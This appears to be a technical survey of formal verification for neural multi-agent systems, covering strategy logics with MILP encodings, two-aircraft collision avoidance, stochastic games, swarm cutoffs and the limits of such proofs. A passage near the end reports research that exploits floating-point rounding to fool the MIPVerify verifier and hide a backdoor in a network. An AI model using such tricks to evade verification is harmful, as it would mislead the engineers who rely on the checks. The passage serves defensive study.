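1. Every agent, including the environment, picks an action that its protocol permits in its current local state.
2. All of them act at once. The agents update their private states, and the environment updates its state.
3. Each agent's network takes the environment's new state, the agent's new private state and its old percept, and returns a new percept.

An agent therefore always acts on the percept from the end of the previous cycle. Because the network also takes the old percept as input, an agent can have a little memory without a recurrent network.

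The model would also support the definition of knowledge used in MCMAS, since an agent cannot tell apart two states in which its private state and percept are the same. Perception errors would then limit what the agent knows. If a car's network returns "clear" in just one reachable state with an obstacle ahead, the car does not know that the road is clear in any other state with the same private state and percept, even where the network is right. But the specification language for neural interpreted systems covers only time and strategy, so this method cannot check statements about knowledge.

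### Strategies with a fixed number of steps

The specification language is called bounded ATL\*. Its formulas have this grammar, where *p* is a basic fact, *k* a fixed number and Γ a group that may include the environment:

φ ::= p | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏ φ | ΓXᵏ φ

The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏ φ means that Γ can bring about φ at step *k*. Its counterpart ΓXᵏ φ means that Γ cannot prevent φ at step *k*, because whatever Γ does, the others can respond in a way that leads to φ. As in bounded CTL, the logic has no separate negation operator, since negation turns one operator into the other. For example, negating "Γ can bring about safety" gives "Γ cannot prevent danger".

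The bound *k* is necessary because checking properties without a time limit is undecidable even for a single neural agent. A bounded "until" can still be defined as an abbreviation. For instance, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X(safe ∧ ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X safe) means that Γ can keep the system safe at both of the next two steps.

The language is closer to ATL than to ATL\*, despite the star in its name. Akintunde and colleagues prove that ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏ φ is equivalent to *k* nested copies of ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X in front of φ. The group may therefore choose a new strategy at every step, based on the state the system has reached. This makes the check simpler but affects what a positive result means.

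### From strategies to constraints

Suppose an aircraft called "intruder" is 90 feet above another called "own", and the distance between them is growing by 5 feet per second. Over the next second, the own pilot can accelerate downwards at 4 or 10 feet per second squared, and the intruder's pilot can accelerate upwards at 2 or 8. Each acceleration adds half its value to the distance. The aircraft are safe if they end up more than 100 feet apart.

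| | Intruder climbs gently (2) | Intruder climbs sharply (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Own aircraft descends gently (4) | 98 feet | 101 feet |
| Own aircraft descends sharply (10) | 101 feet | 104 feet |

The formula ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X safe is true because both results in the lower row are above 100. To express it as a MILP, we introduce a binary variable for each row and require that exactly one be 1. The chosen row determines two successor states, one for each reply by the intruder, and both must satisfy the constraint for "safe". In general, binary variables select one joint action for the group, and the program includes a successor state for every joint reply by the other agents. For ΓX, the program instead includes a successor state for every joint action of the group, and binary variables select the other agents' reply to each.

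As before, the checker encodes the negation of the specification together with the set of initial states. It looks for a starting state in which the intruder can reply to each of the own pilot's choices in a way that leaves the aircraft at most 100 feet apart. If the aircraft start 90 feet apart, the intruder has no such reply to a sharp descent, so the program has no solution and the formula is true. But if they may start anywhere between 86 and 90 feet apart, the solver can pick 86. A sharp descent then leaves them only 97 feet apart if the intruder climbs gently, so the formula is false.

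Over more steps, each successor has its own successors, and the resulting tree usually grows exponentially with the number of steps. With *b* choices per agent, *n* agents have up to *bⁿ* joint actions at each step. The resulting program can be solved by guessing the binary variables and checking an ordinary linear program, which places the verification problem in coNEXPTIME. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because it includes the earlier problem of checking a single neural agent against bounded CTL.

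Both bounds match those for that earlier problem, so adding strategies and more agents does not raise the known worst case. Akintunde and colleagues leave open whether a search for a violation can ignore initial states whose numbers need more than polynomially many digits. If it can, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### Two aircraft with collision advice

They tested the method on an extended version of VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance system from the single-aircraft study. The original system comes from *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019).

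Julian and Kochenderfer first computed a score for each piece of advice in each situation on a grid, penalizing near collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of advice. They then trained the system's nine networks to reproduce these scores. In their version, only one aircraft has the system and the intruder flies level.

In the extended version, both aircraft have their own copy of the system and both can climb or descend. Each network has four inputs, seven hidden layers of 45 units and nine outputs. The inputs are the difference in altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. The parts of the neural interpreted system are:

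| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Private state | the aircraft's own climb rate |
| Percept | the latest advice |
| Observation function | selects the network for the previous advice, runs it and returns the advice with the highest score |
| Protocol | no acceleration if the climb rate already complies with the advice, otherwise a choice of two accelerations |
| Environment | the difference in altitude, both climb rates and the remaining time |

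The "agent" here is a pilot together with the advisory system, and the percept is a recommendation, not a description of the surroundings. The programmed part describes how a pilot reacts to the recommendation. If *h* is the intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft, *v* stands for climb rates and *a* for accelerations, the physics for one second is:

h′ = h − (v_own − v_int) − (a_own − a_int)/2

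At the start the own aircraft descends at 5 feet per second, the intruder climbs at the same rate, and 25 seconds remain. The intruder begins about 30 feet below the own aircraft, or about 10, 50 or 90 feet above it, with a margin of two feet either way. "Safe" means that the altitudes differ by more than 100 feet, so every run starts in the unsafe zone. The specifications therefore ask whether the aircraft can get out of this zone:

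- ⟨⟨own⟩⟩Xᵏ safe: the own pilot can ensure that the aircraft are safe after *k* seconds.
- intXᵏ safe: the intruder's pilot cannot prevent this.

The second formula is weaker because it lets the ownship pilot's choice each second depend on what the intruder's pilot is doing at that moment.

Akintunde and colleagues checked both formulas for one to five seconds on a desktop computer, with a limit of one hour per check. These are the times for the first formula with everything in a single program:

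| Seconds | 30 ft below | 10 ft above | 50 ft above | 90 ft above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 4.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 303 s | 994 s | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| 4 | timeout | timeout | 3.2 s | 3.4 s |
| 5 | timeout | timeout | 9.6 s | 9.2 s |

Written out in full, the program for five seconds contains 124 copies of the system's transition. Each copy needs at least one network of 315 ReLU units per aircraft, or about 78,000 units in total. The solver can solve the program in under ten seconds only when tight bounds determine in advance whether most of the units are active.

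The alternative, splitting the problem into many small programs as in the single-aircraft study, worked less well. No check covering four or five seconds finished, whether the small programs ran in parallel or one after another, because the encoding rules make the number of programs grow so quickly. With two choices per pilot, the first formula produces 4 programs for one second, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and more than a billion for four. The second formula produces 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 over the same durations. At three seconds, all four checks of the second formula finished, but only one of the four checks of the first did.

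Splitting was still faster in some cases. With the intruder 30 feet below, the first formula took 59 seconds at the third step when the small programs ran one by one and 303 seconds with the single program. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that splitting helps when the formula is false and that a single program is better for showing that no solution exists. If so, the formulas were false for the two starting positions nearest zero and true for those at 50 and 90 feet.

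That cannot be right for every row. Even with the strongest accelerations in the model, aircraft that start about 50 feet apart are at most 74 feet apart after one second, so both formulas must be false there. No advice could separate the aircraft by 100 feet within two seconds from either of the two closest starting positions. The formulas are false in these rows because there is too little time, so the result is not evidence of a fault in the networks. The study does not describe a run in which the advice made matters worse.

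The paper gives the range of climb rates as ±2,500 feet per second, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer use feet per minute. This is probably a slip in the text, but if the networks also received the wrong unit, we could learn little about the real advisory system from the results.

### What a positive result promises a pilot

If the checker returns true for ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X⁵ safe, then from every starting state in the range, the own pilot can choose among the permitted accelerations so that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart after five seconds. This holds whatever the other pilot chooses, provided that both pilots follow their advice.

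Following the advice does not always guarantee safety. In the small example above, a gentle and a sharp descent both comply with an instruction to descend, but only the sharp one guarantees safety. The single-aircraft study by Akintunde and colleagues (2021) required every permitted acceleration to be safe, which is a more useful guarantee for a pilot who knows only the advice. The corresponding formula in bounded ATL\* has both pilots and the environment inside the square brackets.

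The pilot may also lack the information needed to choose well. Akintunde and colleagues use non-uniform strategies, as MCMAS does by default, so the choice of acceleration can depend on the whole global state, while the pilot's local state contains only a climb rate and the latest advice. Suppose the advice is "clear of conflict", which in the original system leaves the pilot free to accelerate gently up or down. To move away from the other aircraft, the pilot should go down if it is above and up if it is below. A non-uniform strategy can make this choice even though the pilot's local state may be the same in both cases.

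A real pilot might see the other aircraft on a display or through the window. In that case the model should include this information in the local state, and the check should consider only uniform strategies. As with the default setting of MCMAS, a negative result is more reliable than a positive one.

A positive result also does not include a strategy, because the checker proves the formula by showing that its negation has no solution. To get a strategy for a particular starting state, an engineer could encode the formula itself. The binary variables in the solution would then show which acceleration to choose at each point.

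The guarantee also covers only the fifth second, when 20 seconds still remain before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. To avoid a near collision, they must be at least 100 feet apart when they lose that separation, and no check in the study covers that moment.

Julian and Kochenderfer covered an entire 40-second encounter, though only with an intruder flying level. They divided the possible situations into 3.65 million cells and used 175 hours of processor time to find which advice the networks could give in each. The resulting set of states contains every reachable state and no near collision. The proof failed when they raised the limit on the pilot's acceleration from a third to half the strength of gravity.

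The guarantee also failed when the pilot could be up to three seconds late in following the advice. If the own aircraft is slightly below the intruder, the system advises a descent. A pilot who is still climbing may end up above the intruder, and the system then advises a climb. The pilot now descends, following the old advice, and the cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet. Preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once was enough to restore the guarantee. The two-aircraft model assumes that both pilots react immediately, so a positive result there does not rule out such a cycle.

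### Games with probabilities

Researchers at Oxford and Glasgow have developed a similar model that uses probabilities instead of worst cases. In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022), agents also perceive through a network, choose actions by other means, and follow the same order of steps in each cycle. But the network must sort observations into finitely many classes, and an agent's local state can change at random. In the paper's example, two cars compete for parking spaces in a square, and a network assigns each position to one of 16 grid cells.

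The analysis returns a number instead of "true" or "false". One agent tries to maximise a total reward and the other to minimise it, and the algorithm approximates the expected total when both play as well as possible. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, so the analysis doesn't need a fixed number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, a penalty of 100 for a crash after 20 steps counts as about 12.

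The network divides the continuous environment into finitely many regions, each with a single percept, and the algorithm uses this division. Under certain conditions on the rest of the model, one value per region can represent the expected total, and the algorithm refines the regions and values step by step. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the approach to agents whose goals are not directly opposed.

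An expected value is more informative than a worst case when some risk is unavoidable, but many good outcomes can offset a rare disaster in the average. Computing it also requires the modeller to supply probabilities, whereas the MILP method needs only a list of possible outcomes. The 2022 games do not solve the pilot's information problem, because Yan and colleagues assume both agents observe the whole state.

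*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption for one of the two agents. This agent's strategy can depend only on its own past actions and observations, so the strategy is uniform and has perfect recall. Strategies can also be random. In the earlier example of a safe with a hidden code, Opener has no strategy that is sure to open the door at the first attempt. But if both codes are equally likely, it can do so with probability one half, and this kind of game distinguishes that from having no chance at all.

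The agent with limited information needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each state of the environment that fits what it has observed. If the other agent also had limited information, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. Yan and colleagues avoid this by assuming the opponent sees everything, which is cautious when safety is at stake. Their algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on the best expected reward and gradually narrows the gap between them.

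One of their examples is a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing. A network trained on real traffic data uses two successive positions of a pedestrian to classify the pedestrian as "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. The car knows only this class and its own speed, and chooses how to brake or accelerate. The pedestrian knows everything and can step into the road or turn back at any time. Analysis showed that the network generally classifies pedestrians as unlikely to cross if they are standing still or moving away from the road. In the game, a pedestrian can exploit this by standing still and then stepping out.

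Computing a complete strategy in advance takes a lot of work. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) presents a method that instead chooses actions during play, where each agent solves only one linear program per step.

| Model | Result | Time covered | What a strategy can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural interpreted system | true or false, in the worst case | fixed number of steps | the whole global state |
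| Stochastic game, 2022 | expected reward | unlimited, with discounting | the whole history of the game |
| Stochastic game, 2023 | expected reward | unlimited, with discounting | one agent's own observations and actions; everything for the opponent |

The 2023 model would suit a pilot who sees only the advice and must plan for the worst the other aircraft could do. It does not cover two pilots who want to avoid each other and each see only their own advice, because it allows only one agent with limited information and treats the other as an opponent.

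## Checking systems with any number of agents

All the systems described so far have a fixed number of agents, but the size of a robot swarm often varies because operators may deploy more or fewer robots each time and some may break down. A proof that a property holds for one swarm size does not establish it for another. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, imagine a protocol that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails with eleven.

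Parameterised model checking is the problem of deciding whether a property is true for every number *n* of agents. The modeller describes one template agent and one environment, and S(*n*) is the system consisting of *n* copies of the template together with the environment. Specifications use variables for agents, so the same formula applies to systems of any size. For example, "for any two different trains *i* and *j*, AG(Tᵢ → Kᵢ ¬Tⱼ)" means that a train in the tunnel always knows that no other train is. With 100 trains this covers 9,900 ordered pairs, but because the trains are copies of each other, checking the formula for *i* = 1 and *j* = 2 is enough.

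That still leaves one check for every *n*. A cutoff is a number *c* such that a formula is true in S(*c*) if and only if it is true in every larger system, so finding one reduces these checks to finitely many.

### Trains and a tunnel

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) gave a first method for finding cutoffs, but the method required all agents to react to the environment in the same way. A second paper from the same year removed this restriction. Its main example has trains on separate circular tracks that all pass through one narrow tunnel. Each train is waiting, in the tunnel or away. A train can enter only when the light is green. The light turns red when a train enters and green again when it leaves. A train that is away can return to waiting at any time, independently of the others.

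With two trains, the system has eight reachable states. Train 1 is in the tunnel in only two of them, and in both, train 2 is either waiting or away. So when train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not.

Checking two trains is enough for 100 because deleting everything that trains 3 to 100 do from any run of the larger system leaves a run of the two-train system. Each trip these trains make through the tunnel starts and ends with a green light, and no other train can use the tunnel in the meantime, so deleting a whole trip makes no difference to trains 1 and 2. If trains 1 and 2 could ever be in the tunnel together in the larger system, they could therefore also be there together in the two-train system.

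In *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that a cutoff exists under two conditions. When there is only one agent, the environment must never block an action that the agent is ready to share with it, and each shared action must be possible in only one state of the environment. The cutoff is then 2 or the number of agents the formula mentions, whichever is larger. Formulas may use only the path quantifier "on all paths", and they may not use the operator X, because counting steps can amount to counting agents.

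Their tool, MCMAS-P, confirmed the conditions and checked the two-train system in under 0.1 seconds. Checking larger systems directly took much longer:

| Trains | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.15 × 10⁷ | 3 s |
| 40 | 2.30 × 10¹³ | 128 s |
| 60 | 3.57 × 10¹⁹ | 1,317 s |
| 80 | unknown | over an hour |

The paper prints 10²⁷ for 20 trains, but this must be a misprint, because the number of states is 2ⁿ + n·2ⁿ⁻¹.

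### When there is no cutoff

Some systems have no cutoff. In another example from the same paper, an agent can run a lap only when the environment is ready, and each lap makes the environment unready again. To make it ready, an agent must move into a dead end and stay there forever. Each lap therefore uses up another agent, so with *n* agents, no agent can complete more than *n* − 1 laps. For any number *c*, the formula "no agent ever completes *c* laps" is true with *c* agents but false with *c* + 1, so no number is a cutoff for all formulas.

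In *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros considers such cycles impractical and points to strong evidence that real systems have cutoffs. But a swarm that permanently loses a drone on every mission would behave much like this example.

In general, no algorithm can decide whether a property is true for every number of agents *n*. Kouvaros cites a 1986 proof by Apt and Kozen. One way to see why is to use agents as memory for a program with two counters. The environment tracks the current line of the program, and the value of each counter is the number of agents in a certain local state. To add one, the environment moves an agent into that state. To test for zero, it uses an action that all agents must perform together and that no agent in that state can perform, so the action is possible only when the counter is zero. A system with *n* agents can run the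 program as long as the counters add up to at most *n*. So "the program never halts" is true for every *n* if and only if the program really never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

Limiting how agents interact makes the problem easier. According to Kouvaros, if all agents move at once, an algorithm can always compute how many are sufficient. A complete method also exists for agents that move one at a time and communicate only through actions they all perform together. If single agents can also interact with the environment, as the trains do, finding a cutoff takes linear time under the two conditions above. Without the second condition, it takes exponential time and may fail.

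### Robot swarms

The alpha algorithm is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. A robot counts as connected if it has enough neighbours within range, and it follows four rules:

| Mode | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | move forward | turn around and switch to coherence mode |
| Coherence | turn left or right at random and switch to forward mode | move forward |

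In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked whether each robot knows that it will be connected infinitely often. The robots moved on a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap around, and their radios had a range of one cell.

The method replaces all robots that the formula does not mention with one abstract agent. This agent records which local states contain at least one robot, but not how many. When a robot leaves a state, the abstract agent can either drop that state or keep it, since other robots may still be there. If the property is true in the abstract model, it is true for every larger swarm. If it is false, the abstract model may be allowing behaviour that no real swarm has, so the tool searches for a cutoff by comparing the abstract model with swarms of increasing size, though this search may never end.

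For the alpha algorithm, the tool found a cutoff of three robots in about nine minutes. Checking three robots took another 15 seconds and showed that the property is false, so it is false for every swarm of three or more. Without the cutoff, checking five robots took 197 seconds and checking seven timed out.

In the counterexample, all three robots start in the same cell. Two go east and stay connected, so they keep going east. The third goes west, loses contact, turns around and follows the other two at the same speed without ever catching up. In a larger swarm, the additional robots can go with the pair. The paper sets the threshold for being connected at two neighbours, yet the pair counts as connected, so the model may count each robot as its own neighbour. The model leaves out collision avoidance, which could change how real robots move.

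Some properties are false for small swarms but true for all swarms above a certain size, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio call an emergence threshold. For robots that all move at once, their procedure always finds a size from which the property is either true for every swarm or false for every swarm, so one check at that size is enough. Their example was the Beta algorithm, another method for gathering robots, and the property that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to every other robot. The procedure gave a size of 16, and they report that the property is false there, so it is false for all larger swarms too. They had not yet implemented the procedure and give no running times.

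### Faulty robots

Designers often choose swarms because the group should keep working when some robots fail. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Kouvaros and Lomuscio add a faulty version of the template, whose variables can get stuck or take wrong values. An ordinary check for all sizes would include swarms in which every robot is faulty, so they add a starting phase in which the environment assigns roles in rotation to fix the share of faulty robots, for example at one in four.

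Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested the alpha algorithm with faults in the robots' direction, their detection of neighbours and their choice of mode. The working robots still knew that they would be connected infinitely often when one robot in four was faulty, but not when one in three was. Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the swarm tolerates any share of faulty robots below 33%, but they report only these two tests, so the result for shares between a quarter and a third is unknown.

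This seems to contradict the 2015 result, in which the algorithm failed even without faults, but the starting conditions probably explain the difference. In the 2017 paper, at least one robot starts out facing each of the four directions, which rules out the run with two robots going east and one going west.

Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), replaced this trial and error with a single computation. Their algorithm evaluates the negated specification from its innermost subformulas outward, as MCMAS does, but it also labels each state with the smallest share of faulty agents that makes the formula true there. The label on the initial state is the share at which the specification first fails.

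### Agents that join and leave

In the systems above, *n* can be any number but stays the same throughout a run. In an auction, however, bidders can join and leave during a run. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) handles this by including every agent that will ever take part from the beginning. Each agent starts in an extra state called "wait" and moves to another called "dead" when it leaves. This turns the problem into ordinary parameterised model checking, provided that only finitely many agents join in any run and none return after leaving.

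The problem is still undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if an agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, the environment's action, and the set of actions the other agents perform, regardless of which agents perform them or how many do.

In one test, robots with slightly inaccurate sensors had to stop in a target area on a short track. The tool verified that every robot always knows that no other robot will ever enter the forbidden area beyond the target. The tool took 30 seconds to build the model, which had about 1.5 million reachable states. For an open version of the train system, which had 45 states, the tool verified that two trains are never in the tunnel together. But it also found that a red light may never turn green again, which Kouvaros and colleagues attribute to trains that leave the system while inside the tunnel. In the version of the model that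 they describe in detail, a train can also wait in the tunnel forever, so a light could stay red forever even if no train ever left the system.

### Any number of neural agents

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) combines this approach with the neural interpreted systems from the previous section. All agents use the same network, and each can detect which actions the group performed but not which agents performed them or how many did.

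Specifications are bounded CTL formulas with variables for agents. They can use either "on all paths" or "on some path", but not both, and they have no operators for knowledge or strategy. The procedure is sound and complete for these formulas.

The procedure works because adding agents only adds possible runs. A new agent can copy everything an existing one does, and the others behave as before because their behaviour doesn't depend on how many agents do the same thing. If a formula about all paths is true for a large group, it is therefore also true for a smaller one. The procedure checks such a formula for every size by using an abstract agent that again records only which local states are occupied.

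For formulas about some path, the implication goes the other way, from small groups to large ones. The procedure finds the smallest group that can reproduce every run of the abstract model for the required number of steps. If the formula is true for this group, it is true for all larger ones. If not, it is false for every size. Kouvaros and colleagues also check all the smaller groups to find out whether the formula is true for every size, though by their theorem, checking the smallest of these would be enough.

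The method was tested on a game in which a colony needs guards. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and gains 1 by resting if another agent is guarding. If no agent guards, they all lose 3. A neural network with two hidden layers of four units takes an agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers. Volunteers may then guard or rest.

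The table shows whether two given agents can both still be alive after a certain number of steps.

| Agents in the colony | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes (0.09 s) | no (1.5 s) | no (5.5 s) | no (61 s) |
| 3 | yes (0.13 s) | yes (0.3 s) | yes (0.5 s) | yes (133 s) |

The result for three agents extends to every larger colony. This is useful because direct checks of six agents over four and five steps did not finish within an hour.

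We can explain these results without looking at the network. When three agents take turns guarding, each loses 2 points on its own turn and regains 2 while the others guard. With two agents, each regains only 1 point between turns, and under the rules at least one is dead after three steps whatever they do, so a better network would not help. Kouvaros and colleagues also checked whether the agents survive on all paths. That property fails after one step, because all the volunteers may rest, which costs every agent its 3 points. The experiment shows that the procedure works, but we learn little from it about what the network learned.

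Kouvaros and colleagues left strategic properties for future work. Gutierrez's *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a model based on game theory that combines neural evaluation with strategic reasoning, but describes the area's formal foundations as limited.

### What identical agents rule out

Agents built from the same template can behave differently because they may be in different states. The template can also include several roles, and Kouvaros describes extensions to swarms with more than one kind of robot. But the number of roles has to be fixed in advance. If every robot trains its own network, or keeps learning after deployment, each new robot needs a new template, and a proof about the existing templates does not cover that robot.

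Many of these methods also exclude protocols that depend on identity or exact numbers, such as one in which robots choose the robot with the lowest serial number as their leader. The 2019 method could be extended to count up to a fixed limit, which would allow a rule that requires at least two guards. The extension would not allow a majority vote, because the number of votes needed grows with the size of the group.

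In the 2024 model, all agents also start in the same state, whereas real robots may start with different battery levels. A modeller can partly get around this by adding a first step in which each agent picks its starting level from a finite list.

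## Whether a proof about the model holds for the real system

Suppose a supplier calls a neural controller "verified" on the basis of a theorem about a set of equations, a list of weights and a formula. To rely on the theorem for the actual machine, we have to check the equations, the solver, the sensors and the formula separately, because a fault in any one can make the theorem worthless. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that systems with this label can still have bugs.

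### Does the model allow everything the environment can do?

The MILP methods cannot handle a pendulum directly, because the pull of gravity depends on the sine of its angle θ. One solution is to approximate the sine. Between 0 and 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the line 0.9589·θ equals sin θ at both ends and is at most 0.008 too low in between. A solver that uses this line checks a pendulum with slightly weaker gravity than the real one.

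The alternative is to enclose the sine between two lines. In the same range, sin θ always lies between 0.958·θ and θ. If the program lets the pull take any value between these lines, every run of the real pendulum is also a run of the model. So if no run of the model reaches an unwanted state, no real run does either. The enclosure adds very little computation here, since it consists of two linear inequalities without any binary variables.

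An enclosing model includes every run of the real system, along with some that cannot happen. A proof about all paths therefore carries over to the real system, but a proof that *some* path reaches a goal does not, because that path may be one of the extra runs. A counterexample may be a false alarm for the same reason.

Most of the Imperial results on non-linear systems depend on how closely the model matches the real system. For networks that imitate the environment, like those in the 2018 pendulum experiments, Akintunde and colleagues do not fix a measure of error. Their example is the average error over a sample of states, which can be small even when the error is large in part of the state space. They note that a network can approximate the environment as closely as desired and that the effect of the error grows with the number of steps, but they do not report the error in their experiments.

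In their equations, an error of 0.01 in the sine would change the angular velocity by 0.0075 per step. If the error always had the same sign, the angle would be off by about 0.0135 radians after eight steps, even before gravity amplified the difference and the agent reacted to it. The smallest angle they tested for was π/500, or about 0.006 radians. A proof at that scale needs a much better approximation of the sine, or an enclosure.

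Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in Cart Pole, Pendulum and Lunar Lander with piecewise-linear ones. They too argue that the approximation can be as precise as desired, but they state no error bound for the experiments. This matters more for properties without a time limit, because a tiny error at every step could eventually carry the real cart out of an invariant that the model never leaves. If the true next state always lies within a distance ε of the computed one, proving that every step from the invariant ends more than ε inside it would rule this out.

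The collision-avoidance studies need no such approximation because their equations are already linear, but their proofs apply to real flights only if pilots and aircraft behave as the equations describe.

Julian and Kochenderfer bounded the dynamics from the start. In one of their examples, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 341,523 cells. In each cell they replaced the cosine in the equations with its smallest and largest values, which gave them a polygon containing every possible next state. They also let an unknown disturbance change the engine's force at every step. They proved that the car reaches the top from any starting state as long as the disturbance is at most 0.25, where full throttle is 1. An engineer can measure whether the disturbance in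 a real car stays within that limit.

They also tried sampling instead of proof to find out which actions the network could choose in each cell. With 100 random samples per cell, they missed an action in one cell.

The proof also does not cover what happens between steps. The pendulum agent acts 20 times per second, and the model allows angular velocities of up to 8 radians per second, so the pendulum could swing as much as 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees, from one step to the next.

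### Did the computer get the arithmetic right?

The proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the single-precision format common in neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. A unit that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the same weights can produce different outputs on different machines.

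Dániel Zombori and colleagues turned this into an attack in their 2021 paper *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. They attacked MIPVerify, which, like NSVerify, encodes networks as MILPs. They built networks whose real robustness differed radically from what MIPVerify computed, and used the same trick to hide a backdoor in an ordinary network. MIPVerify did not detect the backdoor. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the weights defeats this attack, but they expected others to be possible.

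In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard adjusted the brightness of images until MIPVerify's claim that trained image classifiers were robust only just held. Without tampering with the classifiers, they then found slightly altered versions of these images that the classifiers got wrong, though MIPVerify had ruled such errors out.

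Both attacks depend on someone deliberately trying to cause a failure. Rounding is much less likely to matter if the property holds by a wide margin, so it is worth asking the supplier how large the margin is, as well as whether the property holds.

Solvers also enforce constraints only to within a tolerance. By default, Gurobi accepts a binary variable as 0 if it is within 0.00001 of 0. If the bound U in the ReLU encoding is a million, the constraint a ≤ U·δ then allows an output of 10 from a unit that should be off. This can produce a false alarm, which we can detect by running the system from the reported starting state. But if a solver wrongly reports that no solution exists, it gives us no starting state to test. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that rounding could lead to invalid results and wrote that they had encountered no problems, but a false proof would have been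 hard to notice.

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. To catch them, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Each counterexample is a misclassified input within a permitted distance of a correctly classified one, so a verifier that returns "verified" for that case is wrong. The counterexamples occupy regions so small that a standard attack missed them all, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each.

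| Verifier | Hidden counterexamples in supported networks | Wrong "verified" results |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting by unit | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting by input | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting by unit | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting by input | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library that both tools use. It handled average pooling layers correctly only for certain settings, and gave wrong bounds for the others without a warning. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Because verifiers can share code, agreement between two of them is not always independent evidence. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi. Zhou and colleagues did not trace any of these errors to rounding.

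A wrong proof could easily go unnoticed before VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, added a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. In the 2023 edition, Marabou reported that it had verified every case in a set of vision transformers, and no competitor found a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound. In the version of the benchmark described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case had a hidden counterexample, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists an additional network with a different architecture. Some verifiers provide a better safeguard by outputting a proof for a separate program to check, but Zhou and colleagues note that the method is tied to one particular verifier.

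### Does the agent receive what the model gives it?

The network in the pendulum model receives exact measurements, but a real sensor has some error. If we know the largest possible error, we can add the actual error to the model as another unknown within that limit. The proof may then fail, as it did for most of the cruise controllers that Bacci and colleagues tested.

With a camera, we would need a description of every image it could produce for a given position of the car and its surroundings, including those affected by rain, glare or dirt on the lens. Nobody has such a description. Verifiers for image classifiers usually check only the images whose pixels differ from those of one photograph by at most a small amount. A photograph of the same scene taken one step to the left is normally outside this set.

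A practical compromise is to split the claim into a proof and a measurement. We can prove that the controller is safe whenever the estimated position is within, say, half a metre of the true one, and then measure how often the camera system's error is larger than that. The measured frequency is a statistical estimate that applies only to conditions like those in which we took it.

### Is it the right formula?

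A true formula can leave out what matters, like the earlier one that limits a pole's angle in only one direction. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a more extreme case. A program for translating mathematics into formal statements received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The program restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and the false claim becomes provable.

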